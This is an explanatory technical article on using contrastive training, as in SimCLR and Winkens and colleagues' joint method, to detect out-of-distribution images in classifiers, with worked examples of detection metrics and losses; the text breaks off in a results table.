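# Contrastive training for out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks

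## The detection problem and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs to a machine-learning model that differ in kind from its training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed set of classes, even if it belongs to none of them. Contrastive training is one way to make such inputs easier to recognise. The network learns to tell individual training examples apart, in addition to or instead of sorting them by class, so its internal representation of an image holds more information than it needs to predict the class labels. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the task got its name from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution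 Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also proposed the simple detector that researchers still compare new ones against.

### A fixed list of answers

An image classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the most probable class. It therefore cannot answer "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier has to return "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs.

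Such a design rests on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs that arrive in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Laboratory tests usually satisfy it because researchers set aside part of one collection for testing, but inputs in a clinic aren't selected this way. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a public contest in classifying skin lesions. The training images covered eight diagnoses, but the test set also had an "unknown" category. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 images in that category, out of 8,238 in the test set. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) found that the 25 best algorithms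 misclassified 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant. In clinical use, such errors would lead to many needless biopsies. Mistaking a dangerous condition from an untrained category for a harmless one the model was trained on would probably be worse, because doctors wouldn't order a biopsy.

Adding more classes to a classifier helps only so far. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) studies a classifier with 26 known groups of skin conditions, from acne to melanoma. Its validation set alone includes several dozen other conditions as outliers, among them impetigo, pityriasis rosea and trichotillomania. Many of these are rare, so collecting enough training images of each would be slow, and some conditions would always be left out.

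### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. This definition doesn't specify which differences matter. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift and treats them as independent axes. *Semantic shift* means new classes, as when a vision system trained without bicycles encounters one. *Covariate shift* means known classes under new conditions, as when a system trained on daytime images has to work at night. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with $x$ for the input and $y$ for its label, semantic shift changes the distribution of labels $P(y)$ and thereby also $P(x)$, while covariate shift changes $P(x)$ and leaves $P(y)$ unchanged.

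No correct answer for the bicycle exists on the list, so the best available outcome is for the system to reject it. At night a correct answer does exist, and one would normally want the system to find it. Most benchmarks therefore count only images of classes missing from the list as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite, treats a blurry picture of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right label.

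Their formal definition is a little stricter than their practice. It counts a distribution as OOD if one can find regions that hold as large a share of its probability as one likes, short of all of it, but practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals. Taken literally, the definition might also count blurry photographs of dogs as OOD if every training photograph was sharp. In practice, they use the list of labels to decide what is OOD.

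Yang and colleagues offer a broader definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model cannot or should not generalise. Medical image classification can be risky enough that a system should refuse any input that deviates from its training distribution, which could include a scan of a familiar disease from an unfamiliar machine. Similarly, a game-playing agent may need to avoid acting in any environment other than the one it trained in. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) therefore call the notion of OOD task dependent in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Whether a scan is OOD can't be determined from the image alone, because the same scan can be in-distribution for one hospital's purposes and OOD for another's.

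A detector may respond to a different kind of shift from the one its users want to detect. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading methods, though designed to find new classes, relied heavily on covariate shift and so could easily reject familiar classes under new conditions.

OOD inputs also vary in how far they lie from the training classes. *Near OOD* inputs closely resemble those classes, and *far OOD* inputs plainly do not. In a medical example from Winkens and colleagues, a patient with an atypical combination of pathologies is near OOD, and the output of a completely broken sensor is far OOD. They expect the near OOD case to be more common in practice, and it is also harder to detect. Researchers have no agreed boundary between near and far. Zhang and colleagues sort their smaller test collections by what the images show, but for a training set with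 1,000 varied classes they found semantic distance too ambiguous and sorted by how well existing detectors performed. The far OOD label in that setting partly reflects how easy the inputs are to detect, so detectors' better results on far OOD inputs are not very informative.

### From image to decision

A classifier network first passes the input through an *encoder*, which turns the image $x$ into a vector of numbers, its *features* $z$. A final layer turns the features into *logits* $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, one raw score for each of the $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A detector takes some of these quantities and computes a single number from them, the *OOD score* $s(x)$. Despite its name, a high score here means that the input looks in-distribution. The decision rule, in the form that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many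 Behaviors*, give it, compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } s(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise reject it as OOD.}$$

If the input passes, the system uses the classifier's label as usual. If not, it can hand the image to a person. Choosing the threshold $\lambda$ requires no outliers. One scores held-out ID images and sets $\lambda$ so that, say, 95% of them pass. A higher threshold rejects more outliers but also more ID images.

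The simplest score is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, the *maximum softmax probability*, which is just the probability of the winning class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 5, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the score is 148.4/152.1, or about 0.98. If the logits for a second image are 2, 1 and 0, the score is about 0.67. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the first image and reject the second. With three classes, the score cannot fall below one third. Only the gaps between the logits affect it, so logits of 105, 101 and 100 also give 0.98.

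Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against taking this number at face value. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the winning class was 91%, but a real digit still outscored a noise image about nine times in ten. The number was therefore quite good for ranking images, even though it was useless as a measure of confidence. (The comparison of detectors covers why confidence misleads and when the ranking fails too.) Setting a threshold requires only the ranking, but the ranking has to hold for every class one cares about. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* describes a model trained on melanomas and ordinary moles. The model gave keratoses, a type of lesion absent from its training data, lower confidence than moles but about the same confidence as melanomas. A threshold that rejected most of the keratoses would presumably have rejected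 many of the melanomas as well.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers evaluate a detector by using it to score a set of ID test images and a set of OOD images, then measuring how well the scores separate the two sets. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

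AUROC is the fraction of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3. The ID image at 0.9 scores higher than all three OOD images, those at 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than two each, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than one. That makes 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 67%.

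The other common measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold. It is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.4. That threshold also accepts two of the three outliers, those at 0.85 and 0.5, so the FPR95 is 67%. It equals the AUROC here only by coincidence.

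Now suppose someone improves the detector so that the worst outlier's score drops from 0.85 to 0.45. Two more pairs are then ordered correctly, and the AUROC rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%. The FPR95 stays the same because the threshold is still 0.4 and the outliers at 0.5 and 0.45 are still above it. The threshold is this low because of the one ID image with a low score. That image appears in only a quarter of the pairs, so the AUROC can be fairly high despite it, but a threshold low enough to accept it also accepts everything that scores higher.

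The same thing happens at realistic scale. Winkens and colleagues report both measures for their contrastively trained networks on three standard collections of small images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred different classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training data (ID) | Outliers (OOD) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5% | 2.8% |
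| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.9% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 81.8% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates any AUROC of 90% or more as "excellent". The middle row would qualify even though its detector accepts two in five outliers. FPR95 describes only one operating point, so a hospital that wants to accept 99% of ordinary scans would need a different figure. Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are in practice.

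Published FPR95 figures are not always directly comparable, because papers differ in which class they treat as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, treats ID inputs as positive, as the calculation above does. Zhang and colleagues, in version 1.5, treat OOD inputs as positive and let a high score mean OOD. The AUROC is the same either way, since reversing both the scores and the labels leaves every pair in the same order. FPR95 changes, because with OOD as the positive class it is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the original example, catching all three outliers means rejecting every input that scores 0.85 or lower, including three of the four ID images, so FPR95 is 75% instead of 67%.

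### Changing the training or changing the score

There are two ways to try to improve a detector that performs badly. One is to compute a different score from the trained network, which makes the detector *post-hoc*, and the other is to train the network differently. Post-hoc detectors are convenient because they don't change the classifier's accuracy and don't require retraining, which Yang and colleagues point out can be prohibitively expensive for systems already in production.

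A detection score can only use information that the encoder has kept. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two animals largely overlapped. A score based on distance from the training classes in feature space reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A score based on the logits would not recover the lost information, because the network computes the logits from those same features.

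Contrastive training changes what the encoder learns, in the hope that the features will keep distinctions that aren't needed to predict the labels. Deciding whether to accept an input still requires a score and a threshold. Winkens and colleagues, for instance, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class after training and scored an image by its highest density under any of these distributions.

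How well a score works also depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet photographs but with different recipes, some of them contrastive. No detector was best on every network, and many that did well with the standard recipe did worse with others. As classifier accuracy rose above that of the standard recipe, detection did not improve and may have declined slightly. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection, so the study does not show how well training designed for that purpose can do. But its results make it hard to attribute a good AUROC to training alone unless the comparison holds the score fixed.

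## How a contrastive loss shapes a network's features

### What class labels leave out

A network trained on class labels needs to learn only the features that separate the labelled classes. Winkens and colleagues illustrate this using two classes of points in a plane with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. Because $x_1$ alone separates the classes, a network can ignore $x_2$ and still classify every point correctly.

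Suppose one class lies around $x_1 = -1$ and the other around $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$ in both classes. A test point at $(1, 4)$ is far from all the training data. But if the network's only feature is $x_1$, the point looks like a typical member of the second class, and no score based on that feature can flag it. In Winkens and colleagues' version of this example, the detector reached an AUROC of 67% with label-only training and 100% with contrastive training.

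Contrastive training helps because it requires the network to tell individual training points apart. The points $(1, -0.5)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ have the same class and the same first coordinate, so the network needs $x_2$ to distinguish them. This only works if the training data vary in $x_2$. If every training point had $x_2 = 0$, contrastive training would do no more than the labels to make the network keep the second coordinate.

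Label-only training doesn't force a network to discard $x_2$ either. Winkens and colleagues suspect that networks trained this way learn some features useful for near OOD detection, but only by chance, depending on the training run.

### SimCLR step by step

The contrastive part of their method comes from SimCLR, which *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced for learning from unlabelled images. Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images.

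1. Alter every image twice, at random. SimCLR crops out a patch and resizes it to the original size, sometimes flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it. The two results are *views* of the same image and form a *positive pair*. The batch now contains $2N$ views.
2. Pass each view through the encoder to get its features $z$. With the standard ResNet-50 encoder, $z$ has 2,048 numbers.
3. Pass the features through a *projection head*, a small network with one hidden layer, to get a shorter vector $u$, usually of 128 numbers.
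4. Compute the cosine similarity between each $u$ and every other $u$ in the batch.
5. Turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and adjust the encoder and the head so that each view gives a higher probability to its partner.

The loss trains the network to match one view of an image to the other view of the same image among the rest of the batch. In a batch of $N$ images, the $2(N-1)$ views of other images are called *negatives*. The largest batches that Chen and colleagues tried had 8,192 images, which gives 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. After training, they discard the projection head and use the features $z$.

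For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

$$L_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, u_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the projected vectors of the two views, and $k$ runs over every view in the batch except $i$, so the sum includes the partner as well as the negatives. The cosine similarity $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive constant that the researcher chooses before training. The fraction is the softmax probability of the partner, so the loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. SimCLR averages the loss over all $2N$ views, so each positive pair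 counts once in each direction.

The smallest possible batch has two images and therefore four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and the similarities to the negatives are 0.1 and $-0.2$. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the similarities by $\tau$ gives 1.8, 0.2 and $-0.4$, whose exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The partner's probability is 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is $-\log 0.76$, about 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are about 8,103, 2.7 and 0.14, so the partner's probability is 0.9996 and the loss is about 0.0004.

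### What the temperature does

The second loss is so small because both negatives were already far away. If $p_k$ is the softmax probability of view $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity of negative $k$ is $p_k/\tau$. This is how strongly training pushes that negative away, so closer negatives get a stronger push. The pull on the partner, view $j$, is $(1-p_j)/\tau$, which equals the sum of the pushes.

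The table below repeats the example and then moves the first negative closer, from a similarity of 0.1 to 0.8. The partner stays at 0.9 and the second negative at $-0.2$.

| First negative's similarity | Temperature | Loss | Push on first negative | Push on second negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
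| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.69 | 0.0001 |

In the last two rows, the close negative gets about seven times the push of the distant one at a temperature of 0.5, and about 22,000 times the push at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images that the network separates least well.

A low temperature pushes a view hardest away from the negatives that most resemble it, which could help near OOD detection because that task depends on fine distinctions. But a close negative may be another picture of the same kind of thing. SimCLR doesn't use labels and treats every other image in the batch as a negative, so with ten equally common classes, about a tenth of a view's negatives belong to its own class. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls this tradeoff the uniformity–tolerance dilemma. Low temperatures spread the vectors out but also push similar images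 apart. According to *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022), high temperatures give all negatives nearly equal weight, which leaves related images closer together but spreads the vectors less evenly.

A network can get better at picking the right partner in the contrastive task while its features become less useful for classification. Chen and colleagues measured feature quality by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its output. With a temperature of 0.05, the network picked the right partner 90.5% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 59.7%. With a temperature of 0.1, the network picked the right partner slightly less often, 87.8% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy rose to 64.4%. At 1, both figures were lower still, at 59.1% and 58.0%. The best temperature for detection may differ from the best one for classification, and Winkens and colleagues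 got their best detection results with temperatures above 0.1.

### Alignment and uniformity

Cosine similarity ignores length, so one can scale every projected vector to length 1 and think of it as a point on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what the loss does to these points in terms of two properties. *Alignment* means that the two views in a positive pair land close together. *Uniformity* means that the points as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. With $f(x)$ for the point that belongs to input $x$, they measure the two as

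$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}} \lVert f(x)-f(y) \rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \, e^{-t \lVert f(x)-f(y) \rVert^2}.$$

The first averages the distance between partners, raised to a positive power $\alpha$. The second, $L_{\text{uniform}}$, averages over pairs of independently drawn inputs and is lower when their points are farther apart. The positive constant $t$ sets how quickly the effect of distance fades. If every input lands on the same point, $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is 0. If four inputs sit at equal intervals around a circle and $t = 2$, it is about $-4.4$ when averaged over the distinct pairs.

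Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss splits into these two aims as the number of negatives $M$ grows:

$$\lim_{M \to \infty} \left( L - \log M \right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}}\!\left[ f(x)^\top f(y) \right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[ \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\!\left[ e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau} \right] \right].$$

The first term, alignment, is lowest only when all views of an image map to exactly the same point. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the features are distributed perfectly evenly over the sphere, where such a distribution is achievable. No encoder can achieve both perfectly on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per image, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere evenly. Training therefore has to compromise between the two.

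Alignment can make a detector less likely to reject a familiar object in unfamiliar lighting, because the features of a dog photographed in dim light stay close to those of the same dog in bright light. For the same reason, the detector may miss an input that is unusual only in its lighting.

Uniformity helps, as in the two-dimensional example, because spreading the training images out requires features that distinguish them. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, argue that it can also hurt detectors trained on a single class of normal images. If those images cover the whole sphere, every outlier lands near one of them, and a detector can no longer use distance from the training data to identify outliers. The loss also pushes images of the one class apart, whereas a detector would benefit from keeping them in a tight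 cluster.

I doubt that the first argument applies in full to real networks.

The result that contrastive features spread uniformly over a sphere describes the limit of infinitely many images. If 50,000 training images were spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, there would still be plenty of empty space for outliers, because a random point would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.4 to its nearest training image. The loss also acts on the output of the projection head, while detectors generally use the encoder's features, which needn't be uniform. Plain contrastive features still reached a mean AUROC of about 87% in Sohn and colleagues' tests. The features did better after the researchers reduced uniformity, mainly by treating rotated copies of an image as separate images.

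### What the network learns to ignore

The main objection to contrastive training is that alignment teaches the network to ignore whatever the random alterations change. For example, a network trained on photographs of ripe tomatoes with randomly distorted colours learns to give a red tomato and a green one nearly the same vector. A detector based on that vector might therefore accept unripe tomatoes as in-distribution.

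Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. They suspect that a network trained with cropping alone, without colour distortion, matches crops by colour and learns little about the objects. In their experiments, strengthening the distortion from one eighth of the standard setting to the full setting raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of networks trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

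The projection head limits how much information the encoder's features lose. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict which alteration an image had undergone from either the encoder's features or the head's output.

| What to predict | Chance | From the encoder's features | From the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Angle of rotation | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
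| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head had discarded nearly all information about rotation, but the encoder had kept much of it. The objection is therefore strongest against scores computed from the head's output, whereas Winkens and colleagues compute theirs from the encoder's features. Even so, the table may overstate how much of this information a detector can use. The small networks were trained on labelled examples of each alteration, so they could learn to pick out a faint signal. An OOD score has no such training and may barely change in response to a difference that is small compared with the ordinary variation between images.

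In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove a version of the objection. If an input consists of two independent parts and the training task depends only on the first, a representation that keeps exactly what the task needs contains no information about the second. If the classes differ only in that second part, no detector built on the representation can tell known classes from new ones. Choosing different known classes doesn't help, because the choice carries no information about the first part. They call this *label blindness*. To illustrate it, they trained SimCLR on faces for a detector that had to find unfamiliar expressions. Heat maps showed that the network's features responded only weakly to regions such as the eyebrows and mouth.

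The theorem assumes that training removes all information the task doesn't need. The rotation result above suggests that real encoders keep much of it, at least in the layer before the head. Strict independence is also rare. For partial dependence, the argument relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately a label can be guessed from limited information. With ten equally likely labels and no information, the error rate is at least 90%. One bit of information lowers that bound to about 42%. Partial blindness can therefore be serious, but the theorem alone doesn't establish how much of it a given network has.

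A direct test of the colour objection would train contrastive networks with and without colour distortion, then compare how well they detect OOD images that differ from the training images only in colour. Related experiments show that the choice of alteration matters, but they don't isolate this effect. *TS-OOD* (2025) trained contrastive networks on time series. On one dataset, the AUROC averaged over several detectors was 76% when the alteration changed the magnitude of the series and 61% when it added jitter. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tests colour, using ink marks on skin images as the OOD feature, but its experiments with colour distortion concern ordinary classifiers. Detectors were better at finding ink of some colours than of others. Training with distorted colours narrowed the gap for some detectors, sometimes by making the easier colours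 harder to detect. Given these mixed effects on ordinary classifiers, one can't assume that colour distortion simply makes a contrastive network insensitive to colour.

### When one feature crowds out another

A network can also fail to learn a feature that the alterations leave intact. To pass the multiple-choice test, the network only needs enough information to identify the partner. Once an easy feature provides that, training puts little pressure on it to learn a harder one. Researchers call this *feature suppression*.

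Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They placed two digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other in steps up to 80 by 80. They tested how well a linear classifier could identify digits of each size from the network's features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the small digit.

| Training | Both digits 20 × 20 | Other digit 60 × 60 | Other digit 80 × 80 |
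|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 24.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5%, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit at the higher temperature. The large digit remained easy to read throughout. SimCLR also performed well on images with eight digits of equal size, so the presence of several objects alone did not cause the problem.

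In another experiment, each image carried a random number in extra channels, which the alterations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to ruin what the network learned from the image itself, because it could match altered versions of an image by the number alone. A 12-bit number has 4,096 possible values, so in a batch of 256 images about 94% would have a number that no other image in the batch shared.

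in the batch shares. The network could then match almost every pair by number alone and never look at the picture. Larger batches help only slowly, because each additional bit doubles the number of values.

These images are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge, but colour in photographs plays much the same role as the random number. In OOD detection, a small unfamiliar object beside a large familiar one might leave little trace in the features because of suppression. Training for longer or reaching a lower loss wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains why minimising the loss is not enough in general to prevent suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) adds that solutions with missing features can have a loss very close to the minimum, so training easily gets stuck in them.

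### How far joint training and other alterations help

Training on the class labels as well can preserve features that the contrastive loss alone might suppress. In the digit experiment, training with labels preserved the small digit however large its neighbour was. A classification loss can also protect colour if the classes differ in colour and the distortions leave enough of it visible. Winkens and colleagues combine the two losses. The labels also draw each class into a tighter cluster, which counteracts some of the spreading.

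However, labels preserve only the features that separate the known classes. A new class may differ from them in some other feature, which the contrastive loss may have suppressed or trained away. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the network learns the features needed for near OOD detection. Their network was trained on classes that included automobiles and trucks, and it failed to distinguish pickup trucks and buses from them.

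Another answer is to choose alterations that change only what the detector should ignore. This requires deciding before training what counts as OOD. Learning to ignore brightness helps if only new classes count, but if scans from an unfamiliar machine also count, it could remove the differences needed to detect them. Winkens and colleagues say they want features that remain sensitive to the imaging process, including lighting, but their contrastive loss trains the network to match views with different brightness and contrast. These aims conflict, and the encoder can satisfy both only to the extent that the projection head discards the brightness and contrast information instead of the encoder.

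Changing the contrastive task can also recover lost features, but *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* found that changes which improved one feature often made another worse. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* instead adds a second loss that requires the network to predict parts of the input and becomes large when features are missing. According to *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), a related method that reconstructs the input takes too much computation for very large models.

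## Joint contrastive and supervised training

Winkens and colleagues at Google Health and DeepMind combined the contrastive loss with training on class labels and scored new images with one Gaussian per class. Their detector did better than most earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but only part of the improvement came from contrastive training. On the hardest benchmark, a small change to the class labels helped more than contrastive training did.

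### Training in two stages

The encoder is a ResNet-50 with layers three times as wide as usual, so the feature vector $z$ has 6,144 dimensions. Two separate heads take $z$ as input. One is a single linear layer that produces the class logits, and the other is a projection head that produces the 128-dimensional vector used in the contrastive loss.

1. Train the encoder and the projection head with the SimCLR loss alone for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 2,048 images. The random alterations are SimCLR's, without the blur.
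2. Add the class labels and train for another 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, or 200 on CIFAR-100. The loss is now $L_{\text{con}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$ with $\lambda = 100$. Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, with *label smoothing*.
3. Pass the training images through the encoder and compute the mean and covariance of the features for each class. These define one Gaussian per class.
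4. Score a new image by the highest density that any of the Gaussians assigns to its features, and reject it if the score is below the threshold.

None of these steps needs OOD images, and the first doesn't need labels either. Winkens and colleagues point out that one could add unlabelled images, such as routine hospital scans, to the first step without removing the unusual ones. They didn't try this, and trained only on ID images.

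### Label smoothing

A classifier normally trains towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The softmax function never quite reaches 1, so the network can always lower the loss a little by raising the correct logit further above the rest. This spreads the features out. Label smoothing sets a target that the network can reach. With $K$ classes, and with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the new target for class $k$ is

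$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\, y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Winkens and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. Each wrong class therefore has a target of 0.001 on both datasets, and the correct class has a target of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.901 on CIFAR-100. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.991/0.001) \approx 6.9$ on CIFAR-10 and $\log(0.901/0.001) \approx 6.8$ on CIFAR-100, and it increases if the gap grows beyond that.

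Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, plotted the features of networks trained with and without label smoothing. Smoothing turned broad class clusters into tight, roughly equally spaced ones. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) reports the same pattern for images of clothing. Winkens and colleagues wanted tight clusters because they expected a Gaussian to fit them better.

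Smoothing also removes information. In a network trained without it, Müller and colleagues could see how much a particular picture of a poodle resembled a tench, a kind of fish, but with smoothing this information was almost gone. The network still has room to keep the differences between images of one class that contrastive training rewards, because the classification loss depends on the features only through the logits. There are at most 100 logits, which leaves thousands of the 6,144 feature dimensions free for differences that don't affect them.

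### One Gaussian per class

If class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_c \left[ -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c) - \log\!\left( (2\pi)^n \det \Sigma_c \right) \right],$$

where $n$ is the number of features, here 6,144. The expression in brackets is twice the logarithm of the Gaussian density. The factor of two doesn't change the order of the scores. The first term is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the image lies from the class mean relative to the spread of the class in that direction. The second term lowers the score for classes with a wide spread, because a wide Gaussian is lower at its centre than a narrow one.

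Suppose there is only one feature. Class A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. An image with a feature value of 4 is closer to A's mean, but it is four standard deviations from that mean and only two from B's. Its score is $-16 - 1.8 = -17.8$ under A and $-4 - 4.0 = -8.0$ under B, so the detector uses $-8.0$.

An image at the mean of B scores $-4.0$ and one at the mean of A scores $-1.8$, so the same threshold is stricter for B. This effect can become large in 6,144 dimensions. If one class is 1% wider than another in every direction, its second term is lower by about 122. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distances of a class's own images would have a standard deviation of only about 111. The threshold could therefore reject many more of the slightly wider class's own images.

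An earlier detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), avoids this problem by using one covariance matrix for all classes, which makes the second term a constant. It also combines scores from several layers of the network. Winkens and colleagues use only the final features, because finding the best weights for the layers would require labelled OOD images.

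### Results against earlier detectors

The table gives AUROCs for three pairs of datasets, with the training data named first.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.1% | 86.4% | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| Earlier Mahalanobis detector | 77.5% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 88.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 75.7% | 93.3% | 98.4% | 89.1% |
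| Joint training | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% | 90.2% |

Joint training had the best average, but outlier exposure, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), was still ahead on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure needs an extra set of training images marked as OOD, and the earlier Mahalanobis detector used OOD images for tuning.

Winkens and colleagues emphasise near OOD detection, but their method improves least on softmax probability for the pair they classify as near OOD. The gain is 1.2 points for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 9.6 points for the house numbers in SVHN. The method also misses many outliers, with an FPR95 of 81.8% on the near OOD pair and 39.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

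### What each ingredient contributes

For near OOD detection, the evidence comes from a different comparison. Winkens and colleagues train the same wide network with and without each component, always using the Gaussian score. The AUROCs below are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points.

| Training | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
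|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
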